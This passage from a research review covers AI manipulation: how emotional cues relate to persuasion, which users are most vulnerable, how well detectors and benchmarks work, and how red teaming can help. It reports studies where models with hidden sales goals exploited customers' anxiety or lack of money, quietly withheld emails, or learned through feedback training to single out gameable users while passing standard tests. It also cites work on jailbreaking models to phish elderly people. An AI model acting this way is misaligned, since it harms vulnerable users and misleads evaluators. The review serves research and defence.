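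Across the strategies, there was no significant correlation between how much a conversation changed opinions and how many people signed the petition. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support it, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did, which likely helps explain the lack of correlation. Pressure, encouragement or a plan can still move people to act when they already agree and may not need more facts.

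A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss much of what emotional tactics do. This matters especially for financial harm, because people lose money when they pay, whatever opinions they report. Akbulut and colleagues did measure actions, and the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference to any of them. But their tasks involved small bonuses, and signing a petition carries little risk, so none of these experiments shows what would happen with a pension or a medical decision.

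Facts can also move people to act if the facts are about the action itself. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI compete with professional fundraisers to raise money for Save the Children, and told it to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. On average, people gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus after talking to the AI than after talking to a fundraiser. The researchers did not test another AI strategy in that experiment, so the facts may not explain the whole difference. People also rated the AI higher than the fundraisers on emotional appeal and on building commitment.

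### What a list of emotional tactics misses

Suppose the sleep assistant calmly makes 20 claims about a supplement and six are false. It does not mention guilt, danger, deadlines or what other customers do. A tester who counted Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues might record a rate of zero, even though the user would come away with several false beliefs and might have bought a monthly subscription.

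The 2024 definition of manipulation covers these false claims, but the list of cues omits them. Besides counting emotional cues, a tester could check whether each important claim is true and whether the assistant left out evidence that would probably change the decision.

This evidence also qualifies the argument that reducing manipulation will prevent harmful outcomes. Removing appeals to guilt or fear may do little to reduce how often a chatbot changes people's minds, at least in short conversations about finance or politics. Removing false claims may not reduce it much either, if the chatbot replaces them with equally persuasive true ones. But people would then base their decisions on better information, and that may be the benefit of honesty even if the chatbot persuades just as many of them.

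Emotional tactics might be much more powerful in a long relationship. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on UK AI Security Institute research with nearly 100,000 participants, Gausen (2025) treats relationship-seeking as a separate capability from persuasion and deception. In the institute's longer studies, people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less, and moderately relationship-seeking systems produced the strongest attachment. Counting claims or running a ten-minute experiment would reveal little about this kind of influence.

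### Why failed manipulation still matters

The weak link between manipulative cues and outcomes does less to undermine the idea of process harm, because manipulation can cause this kind of harm even when it fails to persuade. For example, if an assistant tries to sell a supplement by telling a tired parent that their children are suffering, the parent may not buy the supplement but may still feel guilty.

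Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons for measuring manipulative behaviour before a model's release. First, attempts at manipulation can harm people whether or not they change beliefs or actions. Second, if manipulative cues turned out to predict such changes, testers could use them as an early warning of a model's impact. Their own results don't weaken the first reason, but they give little support to the second. A developer that halves its model's cue rate has probably reduced process harm, but it needs separate evidence before claiming that users will make fewer bad decisions.

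## Who is more easily manipulated, and in which settings?

Most persuasion experiments report averages, which can hide who was affected. If a group's average opinion moves three points on a 100-point scale, everyone may have moved three points, or one person in ten may have moved 30 while the others didn't move.

El-Sayed and colleagues treat differences between users as conditions that change the risk, not as mechanisms. They list six that concern the audience:

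- **Age:** children are easier to persuade than adults, and adolescents and young adults are more impressionable.
- **Mental health:** bipolar disorder, for example, can increase risk-taking.
- **Mental state:** lonely people shared slightly more information with companion agents in an earlier study.
- **Knowledge of the subject:** people who know less are more vulnerable to false information and flawed arguments.
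- **Timing:** a message may work at one moment and fail at another.
- **Social deprivation and insecurity:** someone on a low income may find the promise of a large reward harder to resist.

They also list politics, law, medicine, finance and companionship as sensitive settings. A setting can make manipulation less likely to succeed but more harmful if it does. In politics, for example, people's core beliefs are hard to change.

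Most of the evidence on who is more easily manipulated comes from psychology, neuroscience and business research, and El-Sayed and colleagues expect it to hold for AI-generated messages too. Their entry on age covers only the young, although fraud against older people is a major public concern. In one of their examples, a lawyer relied on court cases that a chatbot had made up, which shows that professional knowledge does not always protect people.

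A user can be at greater risk because they are easier to persuade or because they have more to lose. Someone with little money may be no easier to persuade with the sleep assistant's sales pitch than anyone else, but an unwanted £30 subscription could leave them unable to pay a bill.

### When exploiting a weakness defines manipulation

Susser and colleagues include exploiting someone's vulnerabilities as a decision-maker in their definition of manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues quote this definition, but their own refers to cognitive biases and heuristics, which almost everyone has. If an AI assistant frightens an exhausted user into buying something, a tester using El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 scheme would label the appeal to fear and note that exhaustion raises the risk. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, taking advantage of the exhaustion is part of what makes the message manipulative.

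Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, turned the vulnerability-based view into a test. They count a reply as exploitative if it uses something the customer has disclosed as a reason, or as pressure, to take the option the business wants to sell. In their example, a passenger who is very short of money asks an airline's chatbot whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it gave the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

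Testers need both a list of techniques and Jiang and colleagues' test. A list could easily miss this reply, which contains no threat or deadline. The test would miss an invented deadline that a shop shows to every visitor, because it uses nothing the visitor has disclosed.

A vulnerability-based test also has to allow for advice that uses what a customer has disclosed to help them, such as "Money is tight, so take the refund." Jiang and colleagues deal with this by making the business's goal whichever option the model did *not* recommend when it had nothing to sell. This method is only as reliable as the model's original advice, which could be wrong.

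### Traits, states and relationships

Some vulnerabilities, such as a personality trait or a chronic illness, last for years. Others, such as tiredness or panic, pass within hours. A third kind develops as a person uses the system and comes to trust or depend on it. Poverty is a circumstance that may last for a week or a lifetime, so it does not fit neatly into any of these groups.

Lasting traits are fairly weak predictors of who is easily manipulated. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), scores on a questionnaire about susceptibility to persuasion were only weakly and inconsistently related to the results. The clearest link was with need for cognition, a tendency to think effortfully. The AI's success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation higher that people scored on this trait. People with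 more experience of a subject answered more accurately, but the researchers suggest that expertise may protect people less than a willingness to think carefully about the argument.

Asif and colleagues argue that vulnerability may be a response to a message's wording and context rather than a fixed characteristic. In their study of 120 people, those who had three or more manipulative interactions returned to their earlier behaviour 28% more slowly. The evidence is thin because the researchers used their own composite measures and did not compare different types of user.

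The third kind of vulnerability comes from trust. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that people are less likely to take advice from someone they distrust, so trusting someone makes them vulnerable. Krook is especially concerned about therapy chatbots, which only work if users trust them. Telling people they are talking to a machine may not protect them, since users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, quickly became emotionally involved with it.

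El-Sayed and colleagues list companionship as a setting, which obscures that the system itself may help make users vulnerable. Developers have some control over this vulnerability, unlike a user's age. For example, they can stop a chatbot from claiming to miss the user.

However, people do not believe everything they are told by a source they trust. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for four weeks to become familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some of the chatbots secretly argued against their users' views on universal basic income whenever they could do so without arousing suspicion. Attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open conversation in a survey experiment. The researchers explain that the chatbots rarely had a natural opportunity to discuss the topic.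 A companion app may have many more opportunities, because its users often talk about their feelings and relationships.

People also don't have to trust AI for it to change their minds. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, found that the effect was 2.13 points larger for each additional point of trust in AI, but people with low trust still changed their belief by 10.7 points. The researchers explain that the dialogues work by supplying good counterevidence. If that is right, the effect should be larger on people who like to deliberate. Careful thinkers may then be harder to mislead and easier to correct, in which case being easy to persuade is not always a weakness.

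### Three users and the six messages

The table applies these factors to the sleep assistant's six messages. The tired user has slept badly for weeks, the lonely user chats with the assistant every evening, and the expert is a sleep researcher. The entries are reasoned guesses, not experimental results.

| Message | Tired user | Lonely user | Expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial evidence | May skim the figures and accept the conclusion | Low risk | Low risk: can assess the trial |
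| Flattery | Some risk | Higher risk: may not want to disappoint a friendly voice | Some risk: praise for their expertise may make them less careful |
| False deadline | Higher risk: may lack the energy to stop and check | Higher risk if they trust the assistant as a friend | Knowing about sleep does not reveal whether a price will rise |
| Favourable studies only | Higher risk: unlikely to search for others | Higher risk if they rely on the assistant for advice | Lower risk: may know the missing studies |
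| "Most people like you choose this" | Higher risk: offers an easy way to decide | Higher risk: may appeal to a wish to belong | Lower risk: knows that popularity is weak evidence |
| Pre-selected subscription | Higher risk: easy to overlook | No clear difference | No clear protection |

Expertise helps people spot problems with evidence about sleep, but it protects them much less against a false price or a pre-ticked box. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that a product for professionals needs few safeguards.

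### Does knowing the user make AI more persuasive?

If vulnerability matters, an AI system that knows more about its user should be more persuasive. Early results conflicted. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which personalised messages written by language models were more persuasive than generic ones, and another from the same year in which political microtargeting made messages little more persuasive.

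A 2025 debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues is often cited as evidence that personalisation increases persuasion. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as human debaters when it had no personal information about its opponent, and more persuasive when it did. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion. If a human debater would persuade half of a group, an increase of this size means GPT-4 would persuade about 64%.

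Hackenburg and colleagues found much smaller gains from personalization in British politics, whichever method they used. They tried giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal details, and using such details to select the most persuasive reply. None of these added more than one percentage point.

One possible explanation is that conversation already gives a model much of what it needs, because even a chatbot without a profile of the person can respond to their objections. In the same experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. However, the conversations also differed from the messages in other ways, such as how much information they could include.

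More recent work has not settled whether personalisation makes AI more persuasive. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found that neither a warm tone nor contextualised replies significantly affected trust, and that a chatbot combining them was no more persuasive than one with neither. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly implemented personalisation.

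These experiments mostly concern who a person is and what they believe, but a manipulator may care more about how the person feels at that moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined those feelings more directly, in an experiment where 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the chatbot received data about their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to infer their state and adapt its tone.

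Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the sensing data and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear evidence that the effect on opinions had changed.

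With the data, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, which may have been more persuasive whatever the person was feeling. The result therefore does not show that the chatbot read people's emotions correctly. A fairer test would give the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, and check whether the advantage disappeared.

### What models do with a disclosed weakness

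Users often tell a model about their problems, so it can learn about them without sensors or a stored profile. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models on 540 everyday decisions, using pairs of messages that differed by one sentence. For example, one customer would write that money was extremely tight, and the other that it was not an issue.

The researchers then measured how much a hidden sales goal increased exploitation in each version. Suppose the goal raises the rate from 2% to 20% for the customer who is short of money, and from 1% to 9% for the other customer. The increases are 18 and 8 percentage points. The ten-point difference measures how much the model targets financial strain, because subtracting the second increase removes the general effect of telling a model to sell.

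| Disclosure | Extra exploitation in nine open-source models | Most common tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +6.7 points | Promising emotional relief |
| Lack of money | +10.4 points | Presenting the cost as a saving or an investment |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 points | Flattery, or appeals to authority and other people's choices |
| Nobody to talk to | No clear effect | Offering to be someone the customer can rely on |

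The negative figure means that models exploited customers' claims that they understood the subject more often than their admissions that they didn't. This is another reason not to treat knowledge as complete protection.

The kind of sale mattered too. Anxiety increased exploitation by 14.5 points when the goal was to sell a more expensive or faster option. Money worries increased it by 12.7 points when the goal was to make the customer skip a protective step. In one medical example, a model told that its goal was company policy talked a customer out of getting a second opinion before spinal surgery.

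Twelve of the 15 models targeted customers' anxiety or lack of money. The newest Gemini model exploited customers more when they were anxious (by 19.4 points) or short of money (by 21.6 points). But this behaviour is not inevitable, since GPT-5.4-mini became less likely to exploit customers when they were short of money, and GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever promoted the hidden goal. The study measured replies to invented customers, so it does not show how many real people would have followed the advice.

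### Training that singled out susceptible users

The models in that study had instructions to sell. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to target vulnerable people without such instructions.

Researchers repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users approved of responsible advice, but a "gameable" minority approved when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

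A model rewarded for user approval has an incentive to treat users differently. If 98 of 100 users approve only of responsible advice and two approve only of encouragement, a model that advises everyone responsibly gets 98 approvals, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the users apart can get all 100 by giving each user the response they approve of.

The gameable users had profiles that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the researchers removed these hints, which may seem to make the task too easy, and the profiles differed in other ways. It also appeared in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

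Ordinary tests can miss harmful behaviour that affects only a few users. If 2% of users receive harmful replies, a tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none. When 2% of users were gameable, the model Williams and colleagues trained scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved these scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

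Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Here the trigger is a kind of person, and the behaviour can arise from the same process that adapts a model to its users' preferences, without anyone planting it.

The study's main weakness is that language models played all the users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how chatbots already in public use were improved, provides some evidence from real users. It found that people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common, so models that predicted these ratings rewarded flattery. The developers did not train their chatbots directly on these predictions and used them only as an additional score when ranking possible replies. The finding confirms that real feedback can reward flattery, but not that a deployed model has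 learned to single out vulnerable people.

### Minors, older adults and people in distress

The groups that cause the most concern are also the hardest to study. Hackenburg and colleagues' large experiments and De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps recruited adults, and Wei and colleagues' participants were aged 18 to 40, so the results may not apply to a 13-year-old. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) states that widely available chatbots have influenced young people towards self-harm, but this statement does not show how often it happens or which techniques were involved.

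In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), 12 of 108 senior volunteers clicked a link in at least one AI-written scam email. The study had no younger group for comparison, so it doesn't show that age made them more vulnerable.

Evidence about people in distress comes mainly from individual cases. Krook describes a Belgian man whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself, and a user with an eating disorder who received weight-loss advice. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but not whether distress made these people easier to influence, because nobody knows how others would have responded to the same messages.

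An experiment that tried to manipulate children or people in crisis would be hard to justify. Researchers can instead send models messages from invented users, as Jiang and colleagues did. This tests how the model behaves but not how it would affect a real person. Gausen argues that automated tests cannot replace trials with people, because the effect of an argument depends on who reads it, what they already believe and the context.

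### Protection without a profile

A company must identify anxious users before it can give them extra protection. That information could also help a salesperson, or a model trained on sales, decide whom to frighten. A company that promises to use it only for safety may later change its policy, sell the business or lose the data to hackers.

Safeguards based on profiles may also protect fewer people than expected. Suppose an AI persuades 40% of people with an average need for cognition. If the 3.9-point relationship holds, it would persuade about 44 of 100 people who score one standard deviation below average and 36 of 100 who score one above. A safeguard that covered only the low scorers would miss 36 of the 80 people persuaded in the two groups.

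Some protections apply to everyone, so they require no profile. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people saw before talking to a persuasive chatbot. Knowing about AI may not be enough, though. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people with greater AI literacy trusted the chatbot's competence less, but their literacy was not significantly linked to how far it persuaded them.

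A system can also respond to what a user says without storing it. If someone says they are too anxious to think straight, the sleep assistant could stop promoting products for the rest of the conversation and then delete that information. For body data, Wei and colleagues recommend letting people inspect how a system adapts to them and offering a mode that really does not use the sensors.

### The average user or the most susceptible?

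A safeguard designed for the average user could let through Williams and colleagues' chatbot, which treated 98% of people well. But designing every safeguard for the most susceptible person would also block useful messages. For example, an accurate warning that weeks of bad sleep can signal illness might cause panic in someone with severe health anxiety but persuade many others to see a doctor.

Whether to ban a technique for everyone or limit it only in some cases should depend on whether it has an honest use. Customers lose nothing if a shop bans invented deadlines and fake doctors, so there is no reason to allow these even for users who would probably see through them. Fear, praise and personalisation can all be helpful, so limits on them should depend more on the setting and on what the user has disclosed. Jiang and colleagues recommend that software for detecting exploitative replies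 flag them at a lower threshold when a customer mentions distress or money worries, partly because their detectors missed more cases among vulnerable customers.

Before release, developers can test whether a model treats some users differently from others, without collecting personal data. They could send it the same question from invented users who are calm or anxious, financially comfortable or short of money, and judge the model by its worst result instead of its average.

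## Can people or software reliably detect the mechanisms?

Testing a model on invented users only helps if someone can tell which of its replies are manipulative. Ordinary users are not good at this. In Akbulut and colleagues' public policy conversations, one chatbot had just a covert goal and another was told to manipulate. Both argued for only one side, but participants still rated the first 3.7 out of 5 and the second 3.5 for offering a balanced and objective perspective, although the second used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies. Researchers therefore rely on trained annotators and, increasingly, on software.

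### From a definition to a measurement

To measure flattery, for example, researchers write a definition and collect replies that do and don't fit it. Two or more people then label the same replies without consulting each other. If they agree often enough, the researchers use their labels to train a classifier or check an LLM judge, and run that software on thousands of conversations. Without that agreement, the researchers have no clear standard for judging whether the software is right.

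The percentage of replies on which annotators agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators look for flattery in 100 replies. Both find it in 20, neither finds it in 60, and each finds it in 10 where the other doesn't. They agree on 80% of the replies. But each used the label 30% of the time, and two people labeling at random at that rate would agree on 58% (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

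Percent agreement and kappa differ more when a technique is rare. If two annotators each find false urgency in five of 100 replies, but only one of those replies is the same, they still agree on 92% of the replies. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. A common threshold for strong agreement is 0.60, although *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) notes that many texts recommend at least 0.80.

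Very common techniques cause the same problem. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), a study of language models as creative partners, three annotators found sycophancy in most of the replies. Their kappa for sycophancy was 0.111, partly because of this imbalance and partly because they disagreed about how much agreeableness was excessive. Their kappa for tone policing was 0.630.

Annotators can reach higher agreement by discussing their disagreements. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), annotators looking for dark patterns on data brokers' websites began with a kappa of 0.519 and reached 0.737 on a second set after clarifying the borderline cases. This shows that they were applying the same rule, but the rule could still be wrong, since people trained to follow a bad definition could also agree perfectly.

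### Two attempts to label a chatbot's tactics

Akbulut and colleagues built a validation set of 499 chatbot replies from 271 conversations. They collected 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers, along with labels from outside experts and their own team, and used them to test a language model prompted with a few examples.

| Test of the LLM judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear examples, labelled by two to five experts | 94.8% | 92.8% | 93.8% |
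| Difficult examples, labelled by two people | 57.3% | 69.9% | – |

*Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct. Recall is the share of real cues that it finds.*

These figures pool all eight cues, so they don't show whether the judge detects guilt better than social pressure, for instance. The researchers chose the difficult examples from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and included no obviously innocent ones, so these examples were harder than an ordinary sample.

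In a smaller exercise on the difficult examples, the experts agreed more with the judge than with laypeople. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa, was 0.15 for the judge and −0.046 for laypeople. The researchers suggest that the judge had captured a more stable idea of the cues. But 0.15 is only slightly better than chance, so the more cautious conclusion is that neither the judge nor laypeople agreed much with the experts on these examples.

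Smith and colleagues had less success when they tried to label PUPPET's tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently annotated 100 replies, and their agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.352 to 0.486. An LLM classifier barely agreed with them, at 0.010 to 0.106. The researchers abandoned the classifier and had their manipulative chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, so their interface could use that tactic as the label. This let them study how labels affect users, but the method only works for someone who controls the chatbot, and the chosen tactic may not be recognisable in the finished reply.

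Much of the gap between the two studies' headline figures probably comes from the choice of examples. An accuracy of 94.8% on clear examples corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9, but the alpha of 0.15 on difficult ones is close to what Smith and colleagues found. Smith and colleagues used a chatbot designed to hide its agenda, which is unlikely to produce many clear cases.

The tasks also differed. Akbulut and colleagues' judge looked for eight cues, while Smith and colleagues wanted to identify seventeen tactics and five hidden incentives. Some of the tactics are similar, such as guilt and shame, and a well-hidden incentive may leave no trace in the text. Akbulut and colleagues also refined their judge, whereas Smith and colleagues stopped after a pilot, so a more refined classifier might have performed better.

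Even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when manipulation is rare. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations in which the chatbot only had to help the user decide, and the judge found a cue in 1.9% of its replies. Suppose all of these were mistakes, and the judge reads 1,000 replies, ten of which contain a cue. It would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 19 others, so two-thirds of its flags would be false. These false alarms are a bigger problem for deciding whether a particular reply is manipulative than for comparing two models, if the judge makes similar mistakes with both.

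### Which techniques are easiest to detect?

For DarkBench, Kran and colleagues compared human labels with those of three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

| Pattern | Kappa between people and the three models |
|---|---|
| Harmful generation | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Anthropomorphisation | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| User retention | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Brand bias | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| Sneaking | 0.42 to 0.56 |
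| Sycophancy | 0.27 to 0.73 |

The overall kappa of 0.70 to 0.75 may overstate agreement on manipulation because it includes harmful generation, the pattern that is easiest to detect and least related to manipulation. For sycophancy, the models gave the same label as people for at least 89% of replies, but one model's kappa was only 0.27.

Kran and colleagues found that average results for the tested chatbots were similar whichever model did the labelling. An imperfect labelling model can therefore still be useful for comparing chatbots, as long as its mistakes don't favour some of them. A model that mislabelled a warm style as flattery, for instance, would overcount flattery in the friendliest chatbot.

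Propaganda researchers have measured detection by technique for longer. They usually use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. In 2024, Jose and Greenstadt compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus with a smaller model trained to find propaganda in news articles. In *When Agents Persuade* (2026), Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt trained a separate detector for each technique and checked its labels against those of experts.

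| Technique | Best general model in 2024 (F1) | Specialised model (F1) | 2026 detectors' agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | 0.31 | 0.74 | Moderate |
| Loaded language | 0.28 | 0.80 | Substantial |
| Doubt | 0.17 | 0.63 | Low |
| Appeal to fear | 0.16 | 0.48 | Moderate |
| Flag-waving | 0.14 | 0.82 | Moderate |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.11 | 0.60 | Moderate |

The task was hard in 2024 partly because the models had to find the exact phrase that used a technique. When Jose and colleagues asked only whether a sentence contained one, average F1 rose from 0.30 to 0.82. They dropped the technique "doubt" from their later analysis because the detector agreed too little with the experts.

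Newer general models do better on some techniques. In *Unmasking Propaganda* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model scored 0.89 on loaded language and GPT-3.5 scored 0.49. These scores also count correct judgements that a technique is absent, so they can't be compared directly with those in the table. The models still did poorly on clichés, black-and-white fallacies and bandwagon, the label closest to the sleep assistant's "most people like you choose this". Rare techniques also remain a problem, and *ProBel* (2026) reports few examples for many of the 23 techniques in its dataset.

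Jose and colleagues' detectors made mistakes that suggest they rely heavily on individual words. They flagged "Raw sugar prices are languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language, and a message about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving. They also had trouble distinguishing appeals to fear from factual reports about the risk of another earthquake. A detector with the same weakness could flag the sleep assistant's medical warning and miss a lie written in calm, friendly language.

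### What do benchmarks find about current models?

Yue and colleagues used CogManip to test 13 models, including several released in 2026. Each model advised a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, with four exchanges per scenario. GPT-4o then scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of the fifteen strategies, for a maximum total score of 150.

DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 averaged above 30, significantly higher than the other nine models. All four were among the most capable models tested. But GPT-5.4, which ranked second for general ability, was in the lower-scoring group, so a more capable model is not necessarily more manipulative.

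The test's design pushed scores up. Yue and colleagues gave each model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it to write a plan for reaching the goal before each reply. They let the judge read these plans, told it not to give zeros lightly, and said that even "one extra empathetic sentence" could count as manipulation. The scores therefore show how models pursue a hidden goal when they have one, not how often they manipulate people in ordinary use.

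Human annotators also scored 1,680 of the conversations. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how individual annotators used the scale, the correlation between the annotators' scores and the judge's was 0.459. This is well above chance, but one set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, calculated their main scores with fixed rules instead of an LLM judge. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 13,590 scenarios across six tasks. Within each task, they varied three things:

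- **Instructions:** from forbidding manipulation to permitting it
- **Incentives:** how much the model stood to gain or lose
- **Difficulty:** how much manipulation would help the model succeed

| Task | What the researchers measured | What had the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating how much it values a shared resource | Incentives |
| Village fund | Contributing too little to a common pool | Instructions |
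| Email sorting | Hiding messages about a certain topic from the user | Instructions |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false claim | Difficulty |
| Sales | Giving a buyer false or misleading answers | Difficulty |
| Committee | Favouring a candidate it is secretly linked to | Difficulty |

A model's behaviour in one task barely predicted its behaviour in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in each of the first five tasks and measured the correlation between rankings, which is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are reversed. The average was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debate manipulated least in sales. With only six models, each correlation is uncertain, but the results are a good reason not to give a model a single score for manipulativeness.

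Most earlier benchmarks vary one factor in one setting. In the sales task, product quality had more than three times as much effect as the instructions. A tester who varied only the instructions and always gave the assistant good products to sell would therefore miss the main cause of misleading answers.

Zaman and colleagues propose that, in general, difficulty matters most when a model can gain by misstating facts, while instructions or incentives matter most when it can gain by misrepresenting or taking an action. They developed this idea on the first five tasks and correctly predicted the result of the sixth, email sorting, before running it. But six tasks is a small sample, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.106) in an analysis that allowed for similarities between results from the same task.

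### What can't a transcript show?

The email task also shows how a model can manipulate someone without writing anything manipulative. A company secretly told the model that messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. Even when instructed not to treat topics differently, Llama 3.3 wrongly withheld these messages from the user about 20 percentage points more often than other messages. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never did so under any instructions. A judge that read only the model's sentences would find no cue to label, because the harm came from the withheld messages.

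Zaman and colleagues could measure this because they had recorded the correct way to handle each email. For the sales task, they had a list of each product's real features and defects. Outside testers seldom have such records. But the sleep shop has its own price history and commission contracts, so it is better able than an outside judge to detect a false deadline or a hidden interest.

Long conversations pose a different problem because manipulation can build up over many turns. In CogManip, fabrication was most common in the middle of a conversation, while emotional blackmail and attempts to create dependency mainly appeared near the end. A benchmark like DarkBench, which tests a single reply, could miss these later tactics.

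Harmful patterns can take far more than four exchanges to develop. A companion chatbot might ask about a user's friends every evening, sympathise with each complaint, and suggest talking again tomorrow. After several months, the user might have stopped seeing those friends, even though no single message contained a manipulative cue. Software could read the whole history, but it would need labelled examples of harmful patterns that develop this slowly, and none of the datasets described here contains them.

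Tests with simulated users can give very different results from tests with real people. Akbulut and colleagues found this when they compared how often their public policy chatbots used manipulative cues with each group.

| Chatbot | Replies with a cue, real people | Replies with a cue, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Covert goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |
| Told to manipulate | 30.3% | 64.5% |

Akbulut and colleagues think the chatbots manipulated simulated users more because these users talked differently from real people. Another possible reason is that the researchers could prompt the chatbots to behave more aggressively when there was nobody to harm. In both groups, the chatbot told to manipulate used far more cues, so simulations may be good enough to show which of two conditions is worse. They are much less reliable for predicting how often real users will encounter manipulation.

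Simulated users are an even weaker guide to whether manipulation works. Yue and colleagues report a correlation of −0.89 between a model's manipulation score and the simulated user's ability to resist. But the same judge scored both, and the researchers had told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted a weakness, so the correlation may partly reflect the simulated user following its instructions.

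## What can developers do against a mechanism?

Many safety rules for chatbots aim to prevent a particular result. A ban on content that encourages self-harm, for example, applies whether the chatbot argues, flatters or threatens, but it covers only self-harm. Developers can also ban a technique, such as inventing deadlines, on every subject from sleep supplements to loans and petitions, even if the product is good. That ban would not stop a chatbot from calmly arguing for self-harm, so developers need both kinds of rule.

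The rules also require different information. A reviewer applying the ban on self-harm content has to judge what a message might lead its reader to do, while the sleep shop only has to compare a message with its own price list to apply the ban on invented deadlines. Most mechanisms are harder to check than an invented deadline. El-Sayed and colleagues review methods for dealing with them, from testing a model to examining how it works inside. In 2024 most of the evidence for these methods came from other problems, such as hate speech and toxic language, but researchers have since tried several of the methods on manipulation.

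### Evaluation and red teaming

Testing shows a developer which manipulation technique to work on and whether a fix has helped, though it does not stop manipulation itself. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend relying mainly on automated tests, which a developer can run in large numbers, and checking them with experiments on people. In OpenAI's automated test "Make Me Say", a model tries to get another model, playing a human, to say a secret word without arousing its suspicion. El-Sayed and colleagues were also developing a test in which a model tries to persuade human participants to do something harmless, such as downloading a fake virus. Tests like this are hard to design because researchers have to hide the persuasion attempt without mistreating anyone, and because some people are much more cautious than others.

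In red teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave. They might spend an afternoon trying to get the sleep assistant to frighten a customer or deny something it said earlier, then use the conversations in which they succeed as training data. This works best for techniques that appear within a few messages. It is harder to test whether a companion app slowly makes people dependent, because a tester can't realistically spend six months playing a lonely user.

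Red teamers also need to create situations that reward manipulation, for example by giving the sleep assistant a supplement to promote that failed its trials. El-Sayed and colleagues recommend monitoring the system after release and giving users a way to report manipulation. These reports will mostly concern obvious cases, since people cannot report influence they haven't noticed.

### Instructions to the model

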